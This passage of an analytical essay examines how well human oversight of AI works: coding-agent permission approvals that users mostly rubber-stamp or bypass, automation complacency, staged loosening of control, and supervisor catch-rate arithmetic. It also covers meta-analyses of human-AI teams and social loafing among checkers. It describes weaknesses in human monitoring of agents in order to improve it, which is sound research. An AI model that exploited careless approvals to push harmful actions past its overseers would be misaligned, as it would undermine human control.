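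Newer figures suggest that the approvals were often a weak check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of permission requests. Most of the actions were probably safe, and a careful reader would have approved them too. The same users did reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed. But a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed, and by June 2026 nearly half of the tool's command-line users had also written standing rules that, in practice, let almost any command through.

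An approval rate doesn't show how many approvals were careless unless someone knows which requests should have been refused. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but about 5 per cent did when it came after 50 or more other requests.

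The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Anthropic also published the result when it was replacing manual approval with an automated check as the default for most subscribers, which gave it a reason to want manual approval to look bad. But real users would have to catch dangerous commands nearly four times as often as the testers did to stop even half of them. Gomes and McPeak, drawing on their work on Cursor, a competing tool, also write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that people stop reading approval requests carefully after enough of them.

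Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents themselves push humans out of the loop. They build on the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine can do, the less practice its operator gets, and the less ready the operator is to take over when the machine fails. An agent's user needs expertise to judge each step, but the agent does the work that would have kept that expertise fresh. It also produces reasoning, plans and changes faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues note that even experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. That makes the 39 per cent of rejected plans less reassuring, because reviewing a plan is only useful if the agent follows it.

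Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop. Developers can train later systems on people's approvals, and careless approvals would then teach those systems to treat bad actions as acceptable.

Their paper argues a position and reports no new experiment. Much of its evidence on fading skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, or from developers' own accounts. The testers' refusal rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent within a single session, which fits the part of the argument about attention, since a session is too short for people to lose the ability to recognise a dangerous command. The usage data don't show whether months of supervising agents erode that ability.

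### How organisations loosen control

An organisation can decide in advance when to reduce human oversight, which an individual clicking through requests rarely does. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about AI in software and in the systems they build. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default. Many expected to move to a human on the loop, but few organisations had done so.

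A consultant on autonomous underwater vehicles for energy companies said that people have to be in the loop at the start, and that the company can "incrementally release the human" as confidence in the system builds. The vision of an operator sending a vehicle on its mission by pressing one button breaks down into some 250 parts, and engineers have to take each of them seriously.

The consultant had also seen engineers give a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating the controlled tests. On a trial run, the $5 million machine went off course after the third obstacle and set off its own kill switch. The consultant blamed the missing tests rather than the autonomy.

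In defence, by contrast, the law rather than the technology keeps a human in the loop. A software architect who works on surveillance systems told Bosch and colleagues that national law requires a human to be responsible for lethal decisions, and expected that law to change quickly in a war. If that's right, supervision could stay tight for years while the systems improve, then loosen within weeks even though the systems are no more reliable than a month earlier.

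These accounts come from one person per organisation and mostly describe what people intend to do. They are good evidence that people plan a staged release in at least some safety-critical work. The underwater vehicle case shows that engineers may not follow the plan, even where a mistake is expensive.

### Evidence or habit?

Loosening control is sensible if the system has proved reliable. If users were responding to evidence of reliability, they would presumably give an agent more freedom when a better model came out, and keep checking the actions that could do the most damage.

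The usage data are mixed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work in Claude Code (the top 0.1 per cent) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth, with no jumps when new models appeared, and Anthropic suggests that growing trust among heavy users was one of the causes. Both habit and gradual learning from good results would produce smooth growth. Figures from Anthropic's own staff fit the learning explanation. From August to December, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled by Claude's own assessment, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

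It's less clear that people save their attention for the actions that matter most. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies had built on its models. Some human involvement was detected in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because the method sometimes detected a human where there was none. Complex tasks aren't necessarily dangerous, and approving each step becomes impractical as the steps multiply. But one would also expect this pattern if people dropped checks because they were tedious, whether or not the checks were still needed.

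Even a user who paid close attention to the agent's record would learn little about rare disasters from a run of safe actions. If each action has the same chance p of causing serious harm, the chance of n safe actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest value of p that the record leaves reasonably plausible, roughly 3/n. After 50 safe actions, the true rate of harm could still be about 6 per cent. After 1,000, it could be 0.3 per cent, or three harmful actions in every thousand, and an agent that works all day could take a thousand actions quite soon.

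So experience can justify trusting an agent not to make frequent small mistakes, but it takes far longer to justify trusting it not to make rare, serious ones. Bosch and colleagues interviewed an architect of driver-assistance systems who aims for no more than one failure in 100 million hours. By the same rule, showing this from experience alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure. The architect said the field doesn't yet have the tools or methods to show it any other way. The record of safe operation also has to come from the system now in use, so it stops counting when somebody changes the system, as the engineers did when they extended the underwater vehicle's autonomy.

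## Why does a human presence reassure people?

Most patients and bank customers have no record of an AI system's past actions to judge it by, yet many accept its output more readily once they hear that a person is involved. They might expect that person to catch the system's errors, or they might want someone they can hold responsible, or someone they can question and perhaps persuade. A person's presence may also simply make a strange process feel normal. People have good reason to feel safer if the supervisor catches errors, but not if the supervisor only makes the process feel normal.

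In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish nine roles that lawmakers may want a person to play. The person may correct the system's output, take over or shut it down when it fails, give reasons for decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or take responsibility. The person may also serve as proof that somebody has done something, slow the system down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help users interact with the system. One person can fill several roles, and lawmakers rarely say which they have in mind. The same supervisor can likewise reassure two patients for different reasons.

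### Catching errors

Michigan's unemployment agency once used software that, without human involvement, accused people of fraud, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that often went unchecked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. A later audit found that 93 per cent of these accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent where a human had reviewed the case, according to Crootof and colleagues. The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, so human review may not explain the whole gap. But 44 per cent is still so high that anyone who took the review as a sign that the accusations were sound would have been badly misled.

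A person can also notice that a generally sensible output doesn't fit the case. Software that estimates the risk of an operation may assume that blood transfusions are available, which is wrong for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses them. Patients who worry that AI will ignore what is particular to them are worried about this kind of mistake.

People seem to expect the human to catch errors. Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 21 holiday-rental hosts, and most thought of human intervention as someone correcting the AI's errors at the moment of decision. Only a few wanted to know what people had done when designing the system.

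But if this were the main source of reassurance, a supervisor should matter most when the AI is often wrong. Horvath and colleagues mostly found no such pattern in their experiment on visas and parking permits. *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy* (Mok, Nanda and Anderson, 2023) found that people viewed a risk assessment differently depending on whether a human or an algorithm had made it, even when both were equally accurate and equally biased. The study did not test supervised algorithms, but it suggests that people respond to something besides the error rate.

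### Someone to hold responsible

A patient harmed by a bad treatment plan can complain about a doctor, and perhaps sue, but would get little satisfaction from blaming an AI system. Crootof and colleagues think it can be fair to hold a supervisor responsible if that person has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. However, organisations can also blame someone who has none of these. The researcher M.C. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame to protect the technology, much as the front of a car crumples to protect the driver.

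In 2017, the American destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship, and ten sailors died. The crew had lost track of which station was steering because their new navigation system showed this in tiny type. The Navy charged the captain with homicide, then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the system on its destroyers. Blaming the captain didn't fix the design, and it may have made the design's flaws easier to overlook.

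A patient could still find it comforting that a named doctor signed the plan, and accept the plan for that reason.

### Someone to persuade

In *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review*, Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) asked why people subject to an algorithm's decision generally want a human, rather than another algorithm, to review it. They proposed that people want to improve their chances of a favourable result and think a human is easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives preferred human review more strongly. Participants valued interacting with the reviewer because it let them influence the reviewer and make sure the reviewer understood them.

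The link with desire for control is a correlation, so another trait could explain it. But the idea that people want control fits the experiment by Horvath and colleagues, in which losing the right of appeal put people off more than any reduction in the officials' share of the decision.

Someone refused a loan has reason to prefer a human reviewer they can persuade, whether the algorithm missed something or they are just a good talker. A reviewer who is easy to persuade therefore isn't necessarily a good one. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions, found that the submissions stressed human review, but few considered whether procedures built for human errors and biases would work for algorithmic ones.

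People may also want the reviewer to explain the decision. Crootof and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw a decision as less legitimate the more AI contributed to it, although the source of the data mattered far more. A reviewer can give reasons, but one who doesn't understand how the algorithm reached its output invents them afterwards, and the listener usually can't tell them from real ones.

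### Something familiar

In-Mind suggests that even a purely symbolic human can make an AI's decision feel more like the decisions people already know. Similarly, a phone may show a picture of a credit card when its owner pays, which makes the payment feel familiar even though it doesn't need the picture. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many humans in the loop are currently there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risks.

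The Swiss survey by Baumann and colleagues found that the wish for a human grew over the months when ChatGPT became famous. If familiarity were the whole explanation, that wish should have faded as people got used to AI. This is only weak evidence against the idea, though, because hearing a lot about a technology isn't the same as using it for years.

These explanations are hard to separate by asking people about supervisors in general, since a doctor who reviews a plan could reassure people for all of these reasons at once. An experiment at a savings bank came closer to separating them, because the bank's customers never dealt with the person whose advice they received.

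### A banker with the final say

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was thinking of letting customers invest in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about a million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. In September 2021, 27 of the bank's advisers each judged ten loans before and after seeing the AI's risk rating. The banker always had the final say. The bankers' final recommendations matched the AI's in 70 per cent of cases and were right about as often. (The gap was 3 percentage points in the AI's favour, which could easily be chance.)

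That autumn, the researchers recruited 137 customers in two branches. They excluded seven who had given the same answer for every loan, leaving 130. Each customer decided whether to invest €100 in each of ten loans, received advice, and then decided again. The researchers paid out on one randomly drawn decision for at least a tenth of the customers.

The researchers randomly assigned 45 customers to receive the AI's own advice, 42 to receive advice from a banker who had worked with the AI, and 43 to receive the same banker's advice with no mention of AI. For each loan, the "banker's" advice was whatever the bankers had most often recommended. It differed from the AI's recommendation on two loans and from its risk rating on six.

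Customers' final decisions agreed with the advice 15.5 percentage points more often when it came from a banker working with AI than when it came from AI alone. The difference was 21 points for riskier loans and 9 points for less risky ones, each with a margin of error of about 12 points. The 9-point difference could therefore be chance, and the evidence that the loan's risk affected the size of the difference is suggestive at best.

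These estimates also effectively depend on only four loans, the ones on which both groups received the same advice, and only two of those were risky. The analysis adjusts separately for each combination of loan and advice, which absorbs any difference between the groups on loans where their advice differed. Without any adjustment, 79 per cent of decisions on the four loans agreed with the banker's advice and 68 per cent with the AI's.

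Whether customers knew that the banker had used AI made no significant difference to how closely they followed the banker's advice, so the combination of human and machine doesn't seem to have impressed them. They may still have trusted the banker's own skill. The description they read encouraged this trust by saying that the banker could use expertise to give a more accurate recommendation, and that the commission structure gave the banker no reason to mislead them. Customers who got the AI's advice read only about the AI, so the field experiment tested the effect of the banker and the favorable description together.

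### Better advice or a better feeling?

Yang and colleagues ran an online experiment in the summer of 2024 to find out why the banker had an effect. They recruited 100 German speakers and analysed the answers of 87. The loans were the same, but this time everyone received identical advice, and the descriptions were of similar length and did not praise the banker's honesty. The researchers told half the participants that the advice came from an AI and the other half that it came from a banker who had used one. They told both groups that the advice was right about 70 per cent of the time.

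Participants again followed the banker more, by about 7 percentage points after adjustment. This is less than half the effect in the bank, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two effects differ.

The researchers used the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion, to frame their explanation. The model distinguishes a "central" route, in which people weigh the content and quality of a message, from a "peripheral" route, in which they respond to cues such as how they feel about its source. Believing that a banker improves the advice is part of the central route, while taking comfort in the banker's presence is part of the peripheral route.

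To test the central route, the researchers asked participants beforehand how accurate they expected each kind of adviser to be. The average guesses were 65 per cent for a banker, 69 for an AI and 76 for a banker using AI. These expectations didn't predict how closely participants followed the advice, and accounting for them barely changed the banker's effect.

After making their final decisions, participants rated how expert and knowledgeable the adviser seemed ("cognitive trust") and how comfortable they felt relying on it ("emotional trust"). They also said whether the adviser shared responsibility for their decisions. A banker raised emotional trust more among people who had been unsure of their first choices than among those who had been confident. People with more emotional trust followed the advice more. The researchers found no such pattern for cognitive trust, and concluded that the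 banker served mainly as a cue that made people more comfortable with the advice.

This is a reasonable reading, but the evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. At an average level of uncertainty, the banker raised cognitive trust by 0.34 points and emotional trust by 0.31, and neither increase was statistically significant. Participants' answers to the cognitive trust questions were also not very consistent with each other, so the researchers dropped one question, and a poor measure makes it easier to miss a real effect. Accounting for emotional trust reduced the banker's effect only from 7.1 points to 5.9, leaving most of the effect unexplained. And because participants rated their comfort after deciding, some may have felt comfortable with the adviser because they had just followed its advice.

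Participants in this experiment couldn't argue with the banker or ask for reasons, so the hope of persuading someone can't explain the effect. It can't explain the effect of the unseen colleague's check in the hiring experiment either. Shared responsibility is harder to rule out as an explanation. Only 17 per cent of participants thought the adviser shared responsibility for their decisions. That figure was about 14 percentage points higher with a banker, but with 87 participants the difference could be chance. A larger study might well find that some people like being able to blame a banker.

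### Were the customers better off?

Yang and colleagues report that customers who received a banker's advice went on to earn about 45 per cent more than those who received the AI's, and that the gain came from the riskier loans. If so, a cue did people some good by persuading them to follow advice worth following. The published loan details make this less convincing.

The advice happened to be right on all four loans used in the comparison. It favoured two borrowers who repaid and warned against two who defaulted, so anyone who followed it more closely on those loans was bound to do better. The AI and the banker were each wrong on three of the ten loans overall, but the estimate includes none of those mistakes.

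The 45 per cent also comes from a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss. On this scale, going from €0 to €100 counts more than five times as much as going from €100 to €231, the best return on offer. The results are different in plain euros. The first two rows below are averages over all 130 customers, and the last two follow from the loans' terms and outcomes.

| Decisions | Average payoff per loan, from €100 |
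|---|---|
| Customers' first choices, before advice | €115 |
| Customers' final choices, after advice | €111 |
| Following the AI every time | €107 |
| Following the banker every time | €111 |

On average, customers would have earned slightly more by ignoring both advisers. Much of the difference comes from one self-employed borrower, whom both advisers warned against but who repaid at 18 per cent interest over five years. With only ten loans, one such mistake can outweigh several good recommendations. Following the advice did protect customers from some total losses, which a cautious customer might reasonably value more than higher average earnings.

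There is better evidence that the banker influences customers than that the banker helps them. Yang and colleagues warn that a human in the loop could lead customers to rely too much on poor advice. Publishing accuracy figures might not prevent this, since the online participants knew that the advice was right 70 per cent of the time and still followed it more when it came with a banker. Customers also could not see how carefully any banker had worked, so if the bank's advisers began passing on the AI's recommendations unread, customers would have no immediate reason to feel less reassured.

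## Does supervision make reliance more appropriate, or only greater?

The bank's customers followed advice more closely when a banker had the final say. Their reliance became more appropriate only if this increase was larger for good advice than for bad advice.

Most studies of acceptance can't distinguish between these changes. Irlenbusch points out that use, acceptance or delegation alone can't establish that reliance is well judged, because that also depends on how trustworthy the system is. The Swiss survey asked about arrangements rather than outputs, and the experiments on care plans and hiring didn't score any output as right or wrong. Yang and colleagues' comparison in the bank used loans for which the advice was always right. Their online experiment mixed good advice with bad, but the 7-point rise in following the advice is an average over both.

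A better test would show everyone the same mixture of right and wrong outputs, tell only some people that a supervisor had checked them, and measure how much more often those people followed the right outputs and the wrong ones. Until someone runs that test, we can learn more from studying the supervisors. If a supervisor removes errors, people can safely follow the remaining outputs more often, even if they can't tell right from wrong ones themselves.

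### How good a supervisor has to be

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to block a payment as fraudulent. Let e be the AI's error rate. Let c be the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the supervisor overrides, and f the wrongful override rate, the share of right outputs that the supervisor overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong output always corrects it and overriding a right one always spoils it, so:

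final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

The first term covers the AI's errors that get past the supervisor, and the second covers the errors that the supervisor adds.

Suppose the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the supervisor catches 40 per cent of its errors and wrongly overrides 5 per cent of its correct outputs. In 1,000 decisions, the AI makes 100 errors, of which 60 get through. The supervisor also wrongly overrides 45 of the 900 correct outputs, so the total is 105 errors, or 10.5 per cent, which is worse than having no supervisor. If the supervisor instead catches 70 per cent of errors and wrongly overrides 2 per cent of correct outputs, 30 errors get through and the supervisor adds 18, for a final error rate of 4.8 per cent.

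The first supervisor is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, which sounds like good judgement. It isn't good enough, because right outputs are nine times as common. Supervision lowers the error rate only if c/f is greater than (1 − e)/e, and this gets harder as the AI improves:

| AI's error rate | How many times likelier an override must be when the AI is wrong | Highest tolerable wrongful override rate, if the supervisor catches 70% of errors |
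|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 17.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 7.8% |
| 5% | 19 | 3.7% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.07% |

In other words, more than half of the overrides have to be right. An organisation can check this by following up the overrides, even if it doesn't know how often its AI is wrong. It would still have to examine some of the accepted outputs to find out how many errors got through.

The formula gives every error the same weight, which is often wrong in safety-critical work. A supervisor who prevents one death but causes ten unnecessary scans has raised the error rate, yet most hospitals would still want that supervisor. The case for supervision then has to rest on how serious each kind of error is, not merely on the fact that a person is checking.

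A supervisor's catch rate can also fall as the AI improves. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models how better AI gives people less reason to stay attentive, so a better algorithm can produce worse results once a person is involved. Suppose that, in the second example, a new system halves the AI's error rate to 5 per cent, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 20 per cent of errors. If wrongful overrides stay at 2 per cent, the final error rate rises from 4.8 to 5.9 per cent. Dell'Acqua tested the model on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters screened less well when they trusted a high-performing AI too much.

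### People with the last word

The largest body of evidence on supervisors comes from experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95 per cent of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output.

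They measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two groups in standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be averaged. A positive value means that the combination did better:

| Human and AI together, compared with | Average g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the human and the AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
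| The better of the two, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI usually helped people, but when the AI was the better performer, adding a person usually made the results worse. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the average loss was 0.27 compared with the better of the human or the AI alone. The combination gained when the human was the better performer. This is awkward for anyone who wants a human in the loop as a safeguard, because organisations usually consider AI when it might outperform their staff, as In-Mind notes.

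Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. They cite a study by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People who do barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews have little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject.

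Results varied enormously around these averages, so we can't use them to predict how a particular hospital or bank would do. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combinations, because the higher of two scores tends to be one that luck has inflated, especially in small experiments. This bias could explain part of the average loss of 0.23, but probably not the wide gap between the last two rows of the table.

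Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI, but the pattern also appears with generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers. People working with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but in the 171 results that allowed a comparison with AI alone, they fell short of the better of the two by 0.35. AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the figures may be wrong. Still, the two reviews share almost no studies and reach much the same result.

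Many of these experiments may have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. Only 10 had conditions in which participants found out the correct answer after each case. Among results where the AI explained its outputs, the average was +0.30 with this feedback and −0.31 without it. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

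None of the studies varied feedback within a single experiment, so another difference between the studies could explain the gap. But it's plausible that people need to see an AI fail before they can recognise its failures. Many real supervisors don't get that chance. For example, a loan officer who rejects an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid.

### More trust without better judgement

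*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people correctly switched to an AI's answer and how often they correctly kept their own. It used ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to detecting faked videos. Across the datasets, the AI was right 77 per cent of the time. People who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in only 34 per cent of cases when it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80 per cent of cases when it was wrong.

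Treating the averages as if they came from a single task gives a rough picture of 100 decisions:

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 56 |
| Wrong | Right | 21 |
| Right | Wrong | 13 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 |

People alone would get 69 right and the AI alone 77. With the switching rates above, people with AI advice would get about 73.5, because they would catch 45 per cent of the AI's errors but override 18 per cent of its correct outputs. They would therefore be 2.5 times as likely to override the AI when it is wrong as when it is right, and would need to be about 3.3 times as likely to match the AI alone.

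Berger and colleagues analyse such figures with signal detection theory, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong separately from how readily they accept advice of any kind. The usual measure of how well they tell the two apart is d′ = z(share of right advice followed) − z(share of wrong advice followed), where z converts a share into a position on a normal curve. Here d′ is z(0.34) − z(0.20), or about 0.43. Zero would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often.

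A reassuring label could easily change how readily people accept advice without changing how well they judge it. If it removed their general reluctance but left d′ at 0.43, they would follow about 58 per cent of the correct advice that contradicted them and 42 per cent of the incorrect advice. The number of correct decisions would rise from 73.5 to about 76, but the share of the AI's errors that people caught would fall from 45 per cent to a third. This could do more harm than good where the AI's rare errors are the dangerous ones.

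Some of the reluctance comes from having already committed to an answer, which leads people to reject a lot of good advice but also some bad advice. When Berger and colleagues had a second person break the tie by judging independently, that person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disagreements in which it was right. But the second person went against the AI in only 47 per cent of the disagreements in which it was wrong, compared with 80 per cent for people defending their own first answer.

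### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a first answer offers some protection, perhaps supervisors should always give one before they see the AI's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 150 people in Spain. Participants read three criminal cases with witness statements and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. They also saw a rating from a fictitious AI system, which they could confirm or modify. The AI's rating was consistent with the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. About half of the participants judged each case before seeing the AI's rating, and the others did so afterwards.

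In the third case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's wrong rating were right, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw it first. But most of this advantage disappeared at the next step. After those who had judged first saw the rating and responded to it, only 43 per cent were right, compared with 34 per cent of the other group at the same step, and that difference could easily be chance.

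Of the 150 participants, 25 accepted the AI's wrong rating, 58 gave the right one and 67 chose "medium". So 83 per cent overrode the error, but only 39 per cent corrected it. The formula for yes-or-no decisions would miss this difference because it treats every rejection of a wrong output as a correction.

A second experiment had 260 participants, nine cases and clearer witness statements. Again, the order made no detectable difference to the decisions people made once they had seen the AI's rating. In each group, about 30 per cent of participants decided correctly in all three cases where the AI's rating was wrong. This is a demanding standard, since someone with a two-in-three chance of getting each case right would get all three right about 30 per cent of the time.

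Seeing the AI's wrong rating shifted participants' own judgements by only about ten points on a scale from 0 to 100. For defendants whom the witnesses cleared, for example, the average guilt rating was 28 instead of 18. The AI's errors more often made people less sure of the right answer than persuaded them of the wrong one.

Agudo and colleagues modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that rates Catalan prisoners' risk of reoffending. According to the figures they cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it classes as high-risk go on to reoffend. This suggests that officials override the system far less often than the volunteers did. It doesn't prove that they are careless, because they may have good reason to accept most of the ratings outside the high-risk group.

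### Supervisors who caught errors

A computer fault in Pennsylvania gave researchers a rare chance to see how supervisors handle wrong outputs in real, high-stakes work. Staff at Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children, but the fault made some of the scores wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared the staff's decisions with both the score shown and the correct one.

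The staff's decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of the reports whose score was too low and about 30 per cent of the others. The results of the investigations supported these decisions, as more than half of the families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15 per cent of the rest.

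Staff were worse at spotting false alarms. The tool marked the highest-risk reports as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a manager's approval. They investigated 66 per cent of all reports with this mark and 57 per cent of those that shouldn't have had it, so they overrode 43 per cent of the mistaken marks but also roughly a third of the correct ones. Overriding a correct mark wasn't always an error, because staff also had to consider what the caller said and any recent investigation.

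Staff did not ignore the tool. After it was introduced, the share of the highest-risk reports that they investigated rose from 58 to 71 per cent. Had they ignored it, they would also have seemed to correct it, because their decisions would have reflected the families' circumstances rather than the faulty scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the result mainly to what the staff knew. The staff had heard the call and could check the family's records, which still held the correct version of the information the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Participants in Sele and Chugunova's forecasting experiment, whose adjustments made forecasts slightly worse, had none of these advantages. Staff who start work after the tool arrives, however, may never learn to make these decisions without it.

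The loan evaluators whom Irlenbusch mentions also corrected an algorithm's bad recommendations, and the two together made better decisions than either alone. The field experiment, reported in *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025), varied how much information the evaluators had and whether the algorithm gave its rationale.

Lu explained how in an interview for ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was very accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and the improvement came from a fairly small number of well-chosen overrides. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Overrides tended to be useful when the algorithm's output seemed inconsistent, for example when the factors it highlighted didn't fit together. Showing the evaluators its rationale didn't make them disagree much more often, but it made their disagreements more accurate. They approved good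 applicants whom the algorithm would have rejected, without approving significantly more bad ones.

Lu didn't report how large these gains were, so it's hard to say how much a bank would gain for what it spends on evaluators. But the account is consistent with the arithmetic. With an accurate algorithm, a supervisor has to leave nearly all of the correct outputs alone, and a visible contradiction gives some indication of which outputs may need changing.

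Information that the AI lacks also seems to matter here. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a company that lends to small businesses. Its loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations achieved when they had gathered "soft" information, which is hard to put into a database. They added less when their interests diverged from the company's.

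### When somebody else is checking

A user who knows that a supervisor is checking the AI may stop checking it themselves. If two people each have a 70 per cent chance of spotting an error, and their misses are independent, at least one of them will spot it 91 per cent of the time (1 − 0.3²). But psychologists have long found that people put less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone, an effect called social loafing. If loafing lowered each person's chance from 70 to about 45 per cent, the pair would spot no more errors than one person working alone. With a smaller drop, the pair would still do better than one person, but would spot fewer than 91 per cent of errors.

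*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews the few experiments on shared checking. In some, people monitored an automated chemical plant, alone or in pairs. Each person in a pair checked the automation's decisions less often than someone working alone, and in one study both together checked no more than one person did alone. In two aviation studies, pairs detected no more autopilot failures than individuals.

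When people check one after the other, it seems to matter whether the second can see what the first found. In two experiments, Cymek had volunteers search images for rare targets, a task resembling breast-cancer screening. When the second inspectors couldn't see the first inspectors' marks, neither group reduced its effort. When they could, the second inspectors spent significantly less time searching than the first, although they found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments, pairs still found more targets than people working alone. In an earlier study of quality control in chemical production, second checkers who saw a reliable colleague's verdicts also did much less checking, but first checkers who knew that someone would follow them did not check less.

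If this carries over to AI, users may keep checking outputs properly when they expect a later review, but may not when an output is already marked "verified". The second case is closer to the hiring experiment, in which team leaders relied more on recommendations when they believed a colleague had already checked them.

The effect can also arise when the first checker is a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students looked for defects on images of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards on which a robot had apparently already marked the defects. The robot made no mistakes for the first three-quarters of the session, then missed five defects. Students who worked with the robot found an average of 3.3 of those five, while students who worked alone found 4.2.

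The students with the robot searched as much of each board as those without it, spent as long searching, and felt as responsible. The researchers suspect that the students with the robot looked without really taking in what they saw. If so, an employer couldn't detect the problem by recording how long people spend on each check.

The experiment was small, and its p value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. There are also possible explanations other than social loafing. The students who worked alone had been finding unmarked defects throughout, whereas the others had none to find for the first three-quarters of the session, so they may have been out of practice or have learned from experience that the robot could be trusted.

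Few direct tests have used AI advice. The robot's inspection was staged, and the robot was the students' partner rather than a system that another person supervised. Cymek and colleagues call for experiments with AI that has no physical body. None of these studies gave people AI advice and told only some of them that another person was also checking it, so the size of any effect on users of supervised AI is unknown.

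The effect wouldn't have to be very large to do harm. Suppose an AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time and its users, working without a supervisor, catch half of its errors, so that 5 per cent of decisions are wrong. Now suppose a supervisor catches 40 per cent of the errors before the users see them and introduces none. If the users remain as careful as before, the final error rate falls to 3 per cent. If they relax and catch only a tenth of the errors that reach them, it rises to 5.4 per cent, which is higher than it was without a supervisor.

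## Do patients accept medical AI more readily under a doctor's supervision?

Studies seem to conflict on whether a doctor's supervision makes people more willing to accept medical AI. In some, it removes most of their resistance, and in others it removes none. This is partly because researchers compared supervised AI with different things, but that doesn't explain all of the conflict. One might expect supervision to matter more to patients than to almost anyone else, because most patients can't check a diagnosis at all, while people who use AI at work can check at least some of its outputs.

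### Studies in which the doctor helped

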